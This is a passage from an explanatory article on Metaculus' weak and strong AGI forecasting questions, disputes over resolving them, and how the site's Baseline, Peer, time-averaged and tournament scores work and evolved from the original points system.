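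The edit also left Manifold's copy of the question out of date. That market is supposed to resolve by "the same criteria" as the Metaculus question, so if a system passed with 70% in one subject, traders could argue about whether to follow that rule or the minimum printed on Manifold.

### The argument over which tests AI has passed

In October 2026, both questions were still open. The Metaculus median for question 3479 was 3 September 2027, with quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. The median for question 5121 was 8 November 2030, with quartiles in March 2028 and October 2036.

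The lower quartile date of the community's forecast for question 3479 had already passed. Taken literally, this meant the community saw a one-in-four chance that a qualifying system was already public and that Metaculus would eventually recognise it. Some of that probability may have come from people who hadn't updated old forecasts. But some forecasters could reasonably have believed that such a system was already public, because people disagree about how many of the tests AI has passed.

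Ethan Mollick, a business school professor who writes about AI, argued in February 2026 that only the Atari game remained. Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026) reported that he credited GPT-4.5 with the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT. Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reported that he returned to the subject in March, citing a post by the researcher Stefan Schubert.

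The Turing test is the weakest part of this argument. GPT-4.5 passed as human in five-minute conversations, far shorter than those in the Loebner final, and the administrators also expect the judges to be well informed. The Loebner essay draws on personal experience of an online game in which people chat for two minutes and guess whether their partner is a bot. It reports that even an unpractised judge could usually tell, unless a human was deliberately imitating a bot. That was in May 2023, and models have improved enormously since, but the remark shows how much depends on what the judges ask. GPT-4.5's result is good evidence that AI could pass an easier test than the one in the question.

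The other two claims are more plausible. The question requires a robust version of the Winograd puzzles, so a high score on a small or easy set wouldn't be enough. It also requires a 75th-percentile score on the SAT, which was 600 in 2016. Blockchain.News describes this as 75% performance or accuracy, but a percentile is a rank among students, not a share of correct answers. If the limit on SAT exams in the training data still applies, resolving the question also requires knowing what the model was trained on.

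Mollick's list also names three different models, while the question requires one system to pass every test. A single newer model could probably match GPT-3 and GPT-4 on their respective tests, since newer models can usually do what older ones could. But somebody still has to demonstrate this, or a developer has to state credibly that its system can pass.

Metaculus has also run separate questions on two of the tests. The median forecast was 60% among 791 forecasters for *Will the "silver" Turing Test be passed by 2026?* and 70% among 394 forecasters for *Will an AI system do credibly well on a full math SAT*. In December 2024, both questions were closed and awaiting resolution. Rulings on questions like these could help settle disputes about question 3479 if administrators applied the same standards.

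Old benchmarks are a bigger problem for question 5121. In February 2025, Ånestrand found that GPT-4o had scored 88.7% on the knowledge test, just under the required average. For APPS, the set of coding tasks in the fourth test, he cited only GPT-4's score of 22%. He estimated that o3, a much stronger OpenAI model, would score above 50%, but he had to infer this from a different coding benchmark because developers hadn't tested most of the best models on APPS or the knowledge test. His estimate also depended on APPS not containing too many errors. If more than a tenth of the problems had faulty answers, even a perfect programmer might not reach 90%.

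These figures are far too old to show what AI can do now. But developers have moved on to harder benchmarks, so a model could be good enough to pass the programming test without anybody publishing a score. The question partly allows for this, since a developer can state that its system would pass.

### Who decides a disputed case

Under Aguirre's original terms for question 3479, as recorded by Our World in Data, he and "two AI experts chosen in good faith by him" vote on any dispute about whether a system has passed, and the majority decides. He therefore needs only one of them to agree with him. The experts could outvote him, but he can choose people whose views he already knows. The clause doesn't cover what happens if he is unavailable, although the question could still be open after he dies. It also doesn't stop the three of them from forecasting on the question themselves.

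The committee has more power in question 5121. The older terms on Manifold list a committee vote as a third way to resolve the question, alongside a demonstration and a statement by the developers, and whichever comes first counts. The committee could therefore decide that a system would obviously score 90% on APPS, even if nobody had run the test and no developer had claimed success. Metaculus administrators separately judge whether a Turing test was well designed. The terms include no rule for resolving a disagreement if the committee accepts a test that the administrators consider too easy.

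Metaculus now has a more general arrangement for disputes, called a Resolution Council. A council is a person or group named in the resolution criteria who has the authority to choose the answer that best fits the question. Metaculus uses councils to make an Ambiguous resolution less likely on questions it thinks could be among the most important 1% on the site. If a member isn't available, Metaculus may appoint a replacement.

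Councils also let people forecast things that nobody measures precisely. *Long list of AI questions*, a collection of proposals on the Effective Altruism Forum, includes a question on average yearly world spending on AI training from 2024 to 2040, as a multiple of spending in 2023. A resolution council would give its best estimate in 2040. Companies don't publish all their spending, so a question that required an exact official figure probably couldn't be resolved.

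The drawback of a council is that forecasters must predict its judgement as well as the event. This adds little uncertainty to a question about AI spending, because informed people working from the same accounts should reach similar figures, but it could add a great deal to a question about whether a system deserves to be called AGI. A council works best when its members apply fixed tests and use their own judgement only in borderline cases.

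### Rewriting an old question or opening a new one

One reason to leave questions 3479 and 5121 unchanged is that their forecasts go back to 2020. If the median moves two years earlier, readers want to be sure it moved because people became more optimistic about AI progress. If Metaculus replaced the Loebner test in question 3479 with a two-hour test, the median would probably move later as people updated their forecasts, and anyone who saw only the graph might think that AI progress had disappointed them. The change would also affect other questions that use the same definition. For example, Metaculus asks how many months will pass between weak AGI and superintelligent AI, and the answer depends on when weak AGI is judged to have arrived.

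However, what a question measures can change even if its wording doesn't. In 2020, AI was far from passing any of Aguirre's four tests, so a forecast of when a system would pass them all was mostly a forecast of general progress. If Mollick is right that only Montezuma's Revenge remains, the date now depends largely on when somebody gets a large model to explore 24 rooms of that Atari game. A Manifold trader made a similar complaint about a market that uses a Turing test. The trader sold because the leading developers train their models not to appear human, and expected this to delay a pass by years.

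People also worry that question 5121 could resolve too early. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* is a market on whether its creator will feel comfortable calling the system that resolves the question AGI. Traders gave a 76% chance that the creator would find the Metaculus terms too weak. The market had very little trading, so this figure is weak evidence. The creator's concern is still reasonable, because a rigid system that can't develop new abilities for itself might pass all four tests.

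Opening a successor question avoids most of these difficulties. Metaculus can leave the old terms in place, put a better definition in a new question, and let people forecast on both for a while. Matthew Barnett did something like this in July 2022 with his long, informed, adversarial Turing test. In October 2025, the median forecast for his test was 10 May 2029, about two years later than the median for question 3479 at the end of August. Part of that gap must come from the stricter test, but the two questions also had different forecasters.

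Barnett's question had 175 forecasters, about a tenth as many as question 3479, and no forecasts from before 2022. Journalists are likely to keep quoting the older question because it is better known. Metaculus could reduce this problem by linking the two pages prominently and inviting everyone who forecast on the old question to try the new one.

A dated clarification is enough to fix dead links and missing details. A new question makes more sense when the tests no longer represent what people want to know. Removing the 75% minimum from question 5121 falls somewhere in between. It changed what a system had to do, but forecasters who expected the robotics requirement to be met last had no need to change their forecasts, and splitting nearly 2,000 forecasters between two almost identical questions would have made both less useful.

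## Scoring a forecast with the Baseline and Peer scores

The simplest way to score a forecast would be to use the probability it gave to what happened, but this would reward people for exaggerating. Under this rule, someone who said 80% would get 0.8 if the event happened and 0.2 if it didn't.

### Why Metaculus uses a logarithm

Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* uses a fair die to demonstrate the problem. The question is whether the next roll will be a six, so a sensible forecaster believes the chance is one in six, or about 17%. The table gives the average scores for three forecasts over the six possible rolls. The log score in the last column is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

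| Forecast for a six | Average score using the probability itself | Average log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.80 | −0.54 |
| 17% | 0.72 | −0.45 |
| 30% | 0.63 | −0.50 |

If the score were the probability assigned to the actual outcome, someone who believed an event had a 17% chance would score better on average by entering 5%, and best by entering 0%. With the log score, forecasters get the best average score by entering the probability they believe.

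A scoring rule is proper if forecasters can expect their best score by stating what they believe. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a rule strictly proper if no other forecast does equally well. The log score meets this stricter standard. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and enters p, their expected log score is

q × ln(p) + (1 − q) × ln(1 − p).

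The slope of this expression is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p). It is positive when p is below q, zero when they are equal, and negative when p is above q. The expected score is therefore highest at p = q, for any value of q.

According to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (2025), the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses another proper rule, the Brier score, which is based on the squared error of a forecast. The Brier and log scores differ most when someone gives a very low probability to an event that happens. If a forecaster said 0.1% instead of 1%, the squared error rises only from 0.980 to 0.998, while the log score falls from −4.6 to −6.9. Metaculus chose the log score partly because it wants good forecasts of unlikely but important events.

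The rewards for extreme confidence are much smaller than the penalties. Raising a forecast from 99% to 99.9% gains 0.009 if the event happens and loses 2.3 if it doesn't. A forecast of 0% for something that happened would score minus infinity, so Metaculus restricts binary forecasts to between 0.1% and 99.9%.

### The Baseline score

A log score on a binary question is never above zero, which many users found confusing. The Baseline score rescales it so that a forecast of 50% earns 0 and a perfect forecast would earn 100:

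Baseline = 100 × (1 + log₂ p),

where p is the probability given to the actual outcome. For someone who said 80%, log₂ 0.8 is −0.32, so the score is +68 if the event happens. If it doesn't, p is the remaining 20%, log₂ 0.2 is −2.32, and the score is −132.

Suppose a forecaster really does think the event is 80% likely. These are the scores they could expect from different forecasts:

| Forecast | Average to expect | If the event happens | If it doesn't |
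|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | +15 | +26 | −32 |
| 80% | +28 | +68 | −132 |
| 90% | +21 | +85 | −232 |
| 99% | −34 | +99 | −564 |

A small exaggeration costs little on average, but a forecast of 99% turns an expected gain into an expected loss.

A positive Baseline score can require little knowledge, because 50% is often a poor guess. Metaculus reports that 70% of the questions in its main feed resolve No. Someone who entered 30% on all of them without reading any, and left those forecasts standing to the end, would average about +12. The average Baseline score on binary questions that had resolved by November 2023 was +13, though that figure includes people who joined late, which pulls their scores towards zero.

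For a multiple-choice question with N options, the starting point is a probability of 1/N for each, and the formula becomes

Baseline = 100 × (1 + ln(p) / ln(N)).

With two options, this formula is the same as the binary one. For the question about Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds, the baseline is 20% per world. A forecast that matched the community's figures from July 2025 would score +19 if Futurama (27.1%) came about and −33 if AI-Fizzle (11.8%) did.

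### Scoring a curve

On a numeric or date question, the probability of any single exact value is zero. Metaculus therefore uses the height of the forecaster's curve at the answer, called the density. It measures density on a scale where a flat curve that puts all its probability inside the range has a height of 1. The formula is

Baseline = 100 × (ln(f) − ln(u)) / 2,

where f is the forecaster's density at the answer and u is the height of the impartial flat curve. If both bounds are closed, u is 1. The flat curve puts 5% of its probability beyond each open bound, so u is 0.95 with one open bound and 0.9 with two. Metaculus chose to divide by 2 because this gives continuous questions about the same average score as binary ones.

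Metaculus adds 0.01 to the density everywhere in the range, so the worst possible score is −230. It also limits how sharp a curve can be, which caps the density at about 35 and the best possible score at +183.

Suppose a question asks for an AI's score on a benchmark from 0 to 100%, and a forecaster spreads their probability evenly between 60% and 80%. That is a fifth of the range, so the probability density there is about 5. If the answer is 72%, the forecaster scores about +80. If it is 81%, they score −230, the same as if it were 10%.

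Some users dislike this, since 81% was a near miss. Another kind of proper score uses the whole curve and gives credit for being close. Metaculus considered switching to one, but it was more complicated, and many people found its results odd for curves with two peaks. Users were fairly evenly split in a survey, so Metaculus kept the existing method. A forecaster who wants to lose fewer points on near misses has to draw a curve with wider tails.

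The density formula has two exceptions. If the answer falls beyond either bound of the range, Metaculus scores the total probability the forecaster put beyond that bound like a forecast on a binary question. If only separate values are possible, such as whole numbers of days, it uses the probability the forecaster gave to the correct value, with a floor of 0.01 divided by the number of possible values in the range.

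### The Peer score

The Baseline score depends heavily on how hard a question is. *New Tournament Scoring*, a post by Sylvain explaining Metaculus's choices, gives the example of a question about whether the sun will rise tomorrow. If everyone predicts 99.9%, everyone gets a Baseline score of about +100, though nobody has shown any skill. Their Peer scores are all 0, because nobody did better than anyone else.

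The Peer score is 100 times the average difference between a forecaster's log score and those of the others on the question. If the N other forecasters gave the actual outcome probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

Peer = 100 × [ln(p) − (ln(p₁) + … + ln(p_N)) / N] = 100 × ln(p / G).

G is the geometric mean of the other forecasters' probabilities, which is the Nth root of the product of their N probabilities. If G is 50%, a forecaster who gave the outcome a 57% probability gets a Peer score of +13.

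The Peer score is proper because a forecaster can't change the log scores that Metaculus subtracts from theirs, at least when the other forecasters have already decided on their predictions. They can only improve their own log score, and they can expect the best one by reporting the probability they actually believe.

All the Peer scores on a question add up to zero at any moment. Suppose n people have a forecast standing, with log scores that average M. For a forecaster whose log score is L, the formula can be rewritten as

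Peer = 100 × n/(n − 1) × (L − M).

Peer scores measure differences from an average, so they sum to zero across forecasters. If one forecaster scores above zero, at least one other must score below it, even if every forecast was good.

Peer scores can range from −691 to +691 on binary and multiple-choice questions, and from −408 to +408 on continuous questions. These limits imply that Metaculus halves the difference in logarithms for continuous questions, as it does in the Baseline formula.

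### Three forecasters over five days

These formulas give the score at a single moment. Metaculus averages a forecaster's score over the period from the open date to the scheduled close date, and counts any time without a forecast as 0. It weights each forecast by exactly how long it stands, so one that stands for an hour counts 1/24 as much as one that stands for a day.

Suppose a forecaster skips the first day of a five-day question, then predicts 40% on the second day, 70% on the third and 80% on the fifth. The 70% forecast still applies on the fourth day. If the question resolves Yes, the daily Baseline scores are 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, which average to a final score of +27. Metaculus averages scores over time to encourage forecasters to update their predictions, because it wants the forecasts on the site to be accurate at all times.

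Metaculus' invented question with Alex, Bailey and Cedar also shows how Peer scores work. Cedar joins on the second day, Bailey withdraws after the third, and the question resolves Yes. The table gives their Peer scores during each period and their final scores.

| Forecaster | Day 1 | Days 2–3 | Days 4–5 | Final Peer | Final Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex (80%) | +28.8 | +83.7 | +138.6 | +95 | +68 |
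| Bailey (60%) | −28.8 | +40.5 | 0 | +10 | +16 |
| Cedar (20%) | 0 | −124.2 | −138.6 | −105 | −106 |

On days 2 and 3, Bailey's log score is ln 0.6, or −0.51. The log scores of Alex and Cedar are −0.22 and −1.61, which average −0.92. Bailey's log score is 0.405 higher than that average, so Bailey's Peer score is +40.5 for each day. Multiplying it by two days, subtracting 28.8 for the first day and dividing by five gives +10.

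Bailey's forecast was the same on all three days, but the Peer score went from negative to positive when Cedar arrived with a worse one. Alex's score rose for the same reason, and rose again when Bailey left, because Alex then had only Cedar to beat. The Baseline scores depend only on each person's own forecasts and how long they stood. (Metaculus' *FAQ* gives Cedar's total Baseline score as −68, but the formula gives −106.)

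### Why the Community Prediction usually beats zero

Metaculus also calculates a Peer score for the Community Prediction, as though it were another forecaster. The Community Prediction is in the middle of everyone's forecasts, but it usually scores higher than the average person, whose Peer score is 0. According to Metaculus, it averages 12.9, which the site considers very good for anyone competing against its users.

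One reason is that individual errors partly cancel out when many people forecast. The Community Prediction is also less affected by someone who makes a wild guess or forgets to update.

The other reason is that the Peer score compares the Community Prediction with the geometric mean of people's forecasts, and one very low probability pulls a geometric mean down much further than it pulls a median. On the second day of the example, the forecasts were 80%, 60% and 20%. Their median is 60%, but their geometric mean is only 46%, so the Community Prediction's Peer score was +27. The probabilities of No were 20%, 40% and 80%. Their median and geometric mean are both 40%, so the score would have been 0 if the question had resolved No.

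The Community Prediction can have a negative Peer score because it is a median, and a median can be below the geometric mean of the same probabilities. If three people gave the actual outcome 10%, 20% and 90%, the median of 20% would be below the geometric mean of 26%, and the Community Prediction would score −27. An ordinary average of the probabilities could never have a negative Peer score, because it is never below their geometric mean.

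### Coverage and spot scores

Coverage is the share of a question's lifetime for which a forecaster had an active prediction. In the five-day example, Alex had 100%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 80%. Low coverage pulls a score towards zero. Someone who joins halfway through and has a Peer score of +20 from then on finishes with +10. Forecasters who expect a positive score therefore have a reason to start early.

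Time-averaging makes it harder to tell whether a forecaster has good judgement or just more time to update their forecasts. Someone who understands a subject very well may lose points because they were on holiday when important news came out. A spot score avoids this by counting only the forecast that stands at one set moment. The Baseline and Peer formulas are otherwise the same, and coverage is 100% if the person had a forecast at that moment and 0% if they didn't.

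Metaculus takes spot scores when it reveals the Community Prediction, unless it announces another time. Until then, forecasters can't copy the prediction and have to rely on their own research. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* uses spot Peer scores from just before the reveal to compare humans with AI forecasting bots. The humans had three to seven days to forecast, and the bots' questions closed before Metaculus revealed the human Community Prediction.

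A spot score taken when a question closes gives no credit for forecasting early. Metaculus' *What will be the score ratio of the highest performing bot* (2025), which compares a bot's result with those of the top five participants in a tournament, opened on 23 June 2025. Its closing date and spot scoring time were both 23 August. A forecaster could enter a first forecast on the last day and get the same spot score as someone who had held that forecast since June.

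### Questions that end early

Many AI questions ask whether something will happen before a certain date. They can resolve Yes at any time, but can usually resolve No only at the end. If a question resolves early, Metaculus scores the time between the resolution and the scheduled close as 0, which it calls truncation. Forecasters often find this annoying, because someone who was confident and right may get a very small score.

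Without truncation, people could improve their expected scores by lying. Metaculus illustrates this with an employee forecasting whether they will be fired this year. The employee has a 20% chance of failing a performance review this week and losing their job immediately. If they pass, they still have a 5% chance of being fired at the end of the year. The total chance is 20% + 80% × 5%, or 24%. An honest employee would forecast 24% this week and, if they still have the job, 5% for the other 51 weeks.

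A dishonest forecaster says 99% this week and 5% afterwards. The table compares their Baseline scores.

| Outcome | Chance | Honest, no truncation | Dishonest, no truncation | Honest, with truncation | Dishonest, with truncation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fired this week | 20% | −106 | +99 | −2 | +2 |
| Fired at the end of the year | 4% | −328 | −324 | −328 | −324 |
| Not fired | 76% | +92 | +80 | +92 | +80 |
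| Expected score | | +36 | +68 | +56 | +48 |

Without truncation, the dishonest forecaster expects almost twice as many points. If the firing happens this week, the first week's forecast determines the whole score. If it doesn't, that forecast covers only one week out of 52, so the mistake hardly matters. The best dishonest forecast for the first week would be about 93%, nearly four times the true chance.

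With truncation, the first week counts for 1/52 of the score whether or not the question resolves early. Each moment has a fixed weight, so forecasters do best by always giving the probability they believe. Metaculus restricts retroactive closure for the same reason, since it would remove the zeros after an early resolution.

Suppose a question asks whether an AI will win a particular contest within 100 weeks, and a forecaster gives it 90% from the start. If an AI wins after ten weeks, their Baseline score is a tenth of +85, or about +8. If no AI ever wins and they never change their forecast, they get −232. Most of that loss comes from the last 90 weeks, when they could have lowered their forecast as time ran out. Early resolution also reduces the penalty for being wrong. Someone who gave the event 10% for those ten weeks would get −23 instead of −232. On AI questions scheduled to stay open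 for decades, truncation can make the final scores tiny.

A platform's scoring system can be improper even if it uses a proper score at each moment. Good Judgment Open evaluates forecasts with Brier scores, which are proper, but *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (Sempere and Lawsen, 2021) concluded that the platform's scoring rule was not proper.

### How much a score reveals about skill

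A score on a single question depends mostly on luck. Suppose two people forecast events that really are 80% likely, and one says 80% while the other says 90%. On any one question, the overconfident forecaster has an 80% chance of getting the higher score, because they score 17 points more than the other when the event happens. They score 100 points less when it doesn't, so the better forecaster should eventually overtake them. If the questions are independent, the better forecaster has only about a 79% chance of being ahead after 20 questions, and about a 97% chance after 200.

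When Metaculus tried ranking its users by average Peer score, the people at the top had answered fewer than five questions and had been extremely lucky.

Even a few hundred questions leave a lot of uncertainty. In a tournament for bots in early 2026, Metaculus found that the winner averaged a spot Peer score of 18.9 over 288 questions, with a 95% confidence interval from 15.2 to 22.6. The runner-up averaged 18.3, with an interval from 13.5 to 23.0. These results are good evidence that both bots were better than the average competitor, but very weak evidence that the winner was better than the runner-up.

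Peer scores also depend on who else takes part. Metaculus ran a bot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o in four successive tournaments. It finished 4th of 55 in the third quarter of 2024 but 82nd of 96 in the second quarter of 2025. Metaculus had made small changes to the bot and added new question types, so the results aren't perfectly comparable, but much of the fall probably came from stronger competitors using newer models. For the same reason, a score of +13 against other bots can't be directly compared with +13 against the people on the main site.

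Metaculus can compare two forecasters, or two teams, with a head-to-head score, which is a spot Peer score that includes only those two. On a binary question, it equals 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities they gave to the outcome that occurred. A forecaster who gave 60% beats one who gave 50% by 18 points.

The Baseline score doesn't depend on how other forecasters perform, but a high score may reflect easy questions or copied forecasts rather than skill. When a reader asked whether someone could collect Baseline points by entering the community's forecast on every question, Metaculus agreed that this would earn a high total. Metaculus hides the Community Prediction at first, but this limits copying only slightly on a question that stays open for a year, because the copied forecast can stand for almost the whole time.

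## How and why the scoring changed from the original points

Until November 2023, the main score on the site was Metaculus points, which combined in one number what the Baseline and Peer scores now measure separately. Forecasters collected points on every question they answered, and the site ranked them by their totals.

### The formula for Metaculus points

On a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculated a forecaster's points at each moment as

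S = a(N) × L + b(N) × B,

where N is the number of forecasters on the question. L measures how far the forecaster beat chance. If p is their probability of Yes, then L is log₂(p/0.5) when the question resolves Yes and log₂((1 − p)/0.5) when it resolves No. A forecast of 50% makes L zero. Multiplied by 100, L is today's Baseline score.

B measures how far the forecaster beat the community. It treats their forecast as a small bet against each other forecaster, which Metaculus described on an early page about the system. If another forecaster gives the event probability pᵢ, anyone who gives it a higher probability in effect buys a contract from them at the price pᵢ. The contract pays 1 if the event happens, so the buyer gains 1 − pᵢ if it does and loses pᵢ if it doesn't. Anyone who gives a lower probability takes the opposite side, and equal forecasts make no bet. B is based on the average result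 against all the other forecasters. It ranges from −2 to 2, which implies that Metaculus doubled the average.

The weights depend on how many people have forecast:

a(N) = 45 + 15 × log₂(1 + N/30)

b(N) = 30 × log₂(1 + N/30).

With very few forecasters, nearly all the weight is on beating chance. With 210 forecasters, the weights on beating chance and on beating other forecasters are both 90. With 1,674 forecasters, as the weakly general AI question had in August 2025, the weight on beating chance would be 132 and the weight on beating other forecasters would be 175. Popular questions were therefore worth more points, and a larger share of those points depended on beating other forecasters.

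For example, suppose 91 people forecast on a question. One says 70%, 45 say 40% and 45 say 80%. The weights are then about 75.2 and 60.4. If the question resolves Yes, L is log₂(0.7/0.5), or 0.485. The forecaster who said 70% wins 0.6 from each person at 40% and loses 0.2 to each person at 80%, for an average of 0.2, so B is 0.4. Their points are

75.2 × 0.485 + 60.4 × 0.4 = 61.

If it resolves No, L is −0.737. The forecaster loses 0.4 on each bet with the people at 40% but wins 0.8 on each bet with the people at 80%, so B is 0.4 again. They finish with −31 points. (Metaculus replaced the others' forecasts with a smooth curve fitted to them, to save computing time, so the real numbers would have been somewhat different.)

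Metaculus averaged S over time, as it does with today's scores. Until May 2022, it also gave a 50% bonus when a question closed, which put extra weight on the last forecast. It then dropped the bonus and multiplied all points by 1.5.

### What the designers wanted

On the early page, Metaculus listed four aims for its scoring. The score should be proper. The average player should gain when the community is right but not when it is wrong. A player who correctly disagrees with a near-unanimous community should get a large reward, and one who goes along with it a small one. One wild forecast shouldn't change everyone else's score much.

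Both parts of the formula were necessary to meet these aims. L rewards the whole community for being right, which a pure contest between forecasters can't do. B rewards disagreement, and the limited size of each bet limits the damage an outlier can do. Both are proper scores, so adding them with fixed weights gives another proper score. The early page used a slightly different bet, and n/20 instead of N/30, so Metaculus must have adjusted the details later.

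### Points for any outcome

In the example, someone who said 50% would have received 24 points whether the question resolved Yes or No. Any forecast from about 41% to 59% would have gained points either way.

This happened because the bets didn't add up to zero. Two people who disagree each bet at the other's odds, which both consider favorable. When someone at 80% faces someone at 40%, the first gains 0.6 and the second loses 0.2 if the answer is Yes. If it is No, the first loses 0.4 and the second gains 0.8. Either way, they gain a combined 0.4, the gap between their forecasts. A forecaster in the middle of a divided community won more on average from the people on one side than they lost to the people on the other.

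In 2021, the bloggers Zvi Mowshowitz and Ross Rheingans-Yoo objected to this. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, they accepted that the rule was proper but said it gave people bad incentives about whether to forecast and how much work to do. Someone who spent a second on each of a thousand questions could collect more points than someone who researched one question for an hour. In a prediction market, the careless participant would lose money.

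The objection is right about effort, but careless forecasters couldn't safely enter just any number. A reader of Astral Codex Ten listed the points for a real question on which the community forecast was 45%. A forecast of 50% earned 13 or 18 points, depending on the outcome. A forecast of 75% earned 77 points if the event happened and lost 84 if it didn't, and a forecast of 99% lost 351 if it didn't. Choosing numbers at random would have lost many points, and the safe way to collect them was to stay close to the community forecast.

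Anthony Aguirre answered the critics on 27 February 2021 in *A primer on the Metaculus scoring rule* (Aguirre, 2021), promising to cover the rule's shortcomings as well as its benefits. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, he argued that Metaculus becomes more useful as people make more predictions, so a rule that gives the average forecast a small gain is a good way to encourage them. He accepted that people could gain points on some questions even if they were as wrong as possible, but said they would gain many more by being right. People who wanted easy points would do best to repeat the existing forecast, which would not change it but would make the community look more certain than it was. He said Metaculus was working on that problem.

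A reader of Astral Codex Ten replied that people who had entered a number for easy points could still harm the forecast later. If news made an event almost certain, attentive forecasters would update at once, but these people would probably not return, and their old forecasts would keep the median too low. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

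Another reader, who forecast on Metaculus often, defended the points, arguing that the site exists mainly to combine what people know and that ranking individuals perfectly matters less. This reader thought people make too few forecasts, so it makes sense to reward them for making more. This is a good defence of the points as an incentive, but it implies that a high total was weak evidence of skill. Some users were already correcting for this by compiling average points per question, on which somebody who only repeated the median would do badly.

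A third reader asked why Metaculus didn't use a subsidised market maker, a program that always offers to trade at a price set by a formula. The subsidy would still make forecasting worthwhile on average, but nobody could earn anything by repeating the current price.

### The Relative score and the first tournament rule

Metaculus introduced a separate rule for tournaments in April 2021. It used the Relative score, which compares a forecast with the median of the others:

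Relative = ln(p/m),

where p and m are the probabilities that the forecaster and the median gave to the actual outcome. Tournaments used base-2 logarithms until April 2022, but the change to natural logarithms didn't affect anyone's rank or prize.

Metaculus (2022) illustrated the rule with an invented tournament with three questions and a $1,000 prize pool. On the first question, which resolved Yes, forecaster A predicted 10% for two days and 55% for the next two. The median on those four days was 15%, 25%, 55% and 55%. A's daily scores were therefore −0.41, −0.92, 0 and 0, an average of −0.33. A scored 0 and +0.10 on the other two questions, for a total of −0.23.

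The prize also depended on coverage. A had a forecast standing for 100% of two questions and 50% of the third, which averages 83%. Metaculus combined the two numbers into a figure called the Take:

Take = coverage × e^(total score).

Forecaster A's Take was 0.83 × e^(−0.23), or 0.66. Prizes were proportional to Take, so A won $108 despite doing worse than the median. Forecaster B, with a total of +1.85 and 75% coverage, had a Take of 4.78 and won $779.

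Raising e to the sum of the logarithms turns the sum back into a product, so each question multiplied the Take by p/m. Forecasters were in effect betting their whole stake on every question at odds set by the median, so one very good result could decide a tournament. For example, B's score of +1.46 on a question about GDP multiplied B's Take by 4.3.

Metaculus based the rule on Kelly betting, a method for choosing bets so that a stake grows as fast as possible in the long run. An honest forecast maximizes the expected logarithm of the Take, but the prizes were proportional to the Take itself. If the median is 50% and a forecaster believes 60%, an honest forecast multiplies their Take by 1.2 if they are right and 0.8 if they are wrong, or 1.04 on average. A forecast of 99% multiplies it by 1.98 or 0.02, which averages 1.20. Someone with a small share of the pool who wanted the largest expected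 prize therefore had a reason to exaggerate. Sempere and Lawsen had similarly complained in 2021 that Metaculus tournaments encouraged people to distort their probabilities in the hope of finishing among the few who won money.

In November 2021, Metaculus began hiding the median at the start of tournament questions, because a bot that merely copied it could win a prize. In the tournaments that followed, only forecasts made while the median was hidden counted towards coverage.

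### Splitting the points in two

Metaculus replaced its points with separate scores in November 2023. *Scores and medals* (Sylvain, 2023) explains the reasons. Metaculus had found that points were hard to understand because they combined two scores and a weight for the number of forecasters. With separate scores, readers could decide how much each one mattered.

The Baseline score replaced the points. It kept the feature Aguirre had defended, that people can reliably raise their total by making more good forecasts. The Peer score, which always averages zero, replaced the Relative score. Most people had negative Relative scores because the Community Prediction is hard to beat, and many found this demoralising and had less reason to enter tournaments.

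The change to the Peer score mainly moved the zero point rather than changing how accuracy is measured. Both scores start from the logarithm of the forecaster's own probability and subtract a quantity that hardly depends on that probability, so if two people forecast for the whole of a question, whoever has the higher Relative score also has the higher Peer score. A skipped question counts as zero. Under the Relative score, a forecaster who expected to do slightly worse than the median therefore did better to skip the question, but under the Peer score the same person can often gain by taking part.

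Metaculus had also considered improving how it calculated the Community Prediction, but disliked that a better median would have lowered everyone's Relative scores. The idea that led to the Peer score came from Nuño Sempere, one of the two authors who had criticised the tournaments, and Metaculus thanked him for it.

The usual formulas give scores around 0 to 1. In the survey that split users over credit for near misses, most preferred scores that go up to 100, so Metaculus multiplied the new scores by 100.

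### The same forecasts under four scores

The table uses the earlier question with 91 forecasters. Apart from the forecaster being scored, 45 said 40% and 45 said 80%, so the median of the other forecasts is 60%. Each cell gives the score if the question resolves Yes, then the score if it resolves No.

| Forecast | Metaculus points | Relative | Baseline | Peer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | +24 / +24 | −0.18 / +0.22 | 0 / 0 | −12 / +37 |
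| 60% | +44 / 0 | 0 / 0 | +26 / −32 | +6 / +14 |
| 70% | +61 / −31 | +0.15 / −0.29 | +49 / −74 | +21 / −14 |
| 90% | +112 / −247 | +0.41 / −1.39 | +85 / −232 | +46 / −124 |

The Baseline score stopped forecasters from earning points whatever the outcome. A forecast of 50% now earns nothing, and any other forecast loses points if it is on the wrong side. Someone who repeats the median of a divided community still earns a small Peer score for either outcome. Under the old points, everyone's total could rise at once, but Peer scores add up to zero, so other forecasters lose whatever this person gains.

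In 2021, a reader of Astral Codex Ten complained that time-averaging makes people lose points if they don't return to update their forecasts when news arrives. The complaint applies equally to the new scores. In 2023, Metaculus suggested ranking people only by the forecast they held when a question was 10% of the way through its lifetime.

A user called Odd anon raised a different objection to the new system. Someone who researches one subject carefully and guesses casually about others can't mark which forecasts are which, so the guesses can lower their average. Christian Williams of Metaculus replied that the site was considering letting people exclude a question from their Peer average. They would have to decide before their first forecast on the question and couldn't change their decision later, according to the trade-offs document. Williams added that the Good Judgment Project, an earlier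 forecasting project, had asked people to state their confidence but dropped the idea because it didn't work.

### The new tournament rule and the old scores that remain

Tournaments kept the Take until March 2024, when Metaculus began ranking people by the sum of their Peer scores and basing prizes on the square of that sum. Sylvain wrote in *Introducing Simpler, Fairer Tournament Scores* that the new system "better rewards more forecasters".

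The difference between the two rules is large in a long tournament. Suppose two people with full coverage have totals of 10 and 8 in natural logarithms, or 1,000 and 800 in Peer points. The leader would have won 7.4 times as much as the runner-up under the exponential rule, but wins about 1.6 times as much under the square. The new rule also pays nothing to anyone whose total is negative, whereas forecaster A won $108 under the old rule with a negative Relative score. It doesn't need a separate multiplier for coverage, because time without a forecast already adds nothing to the total.

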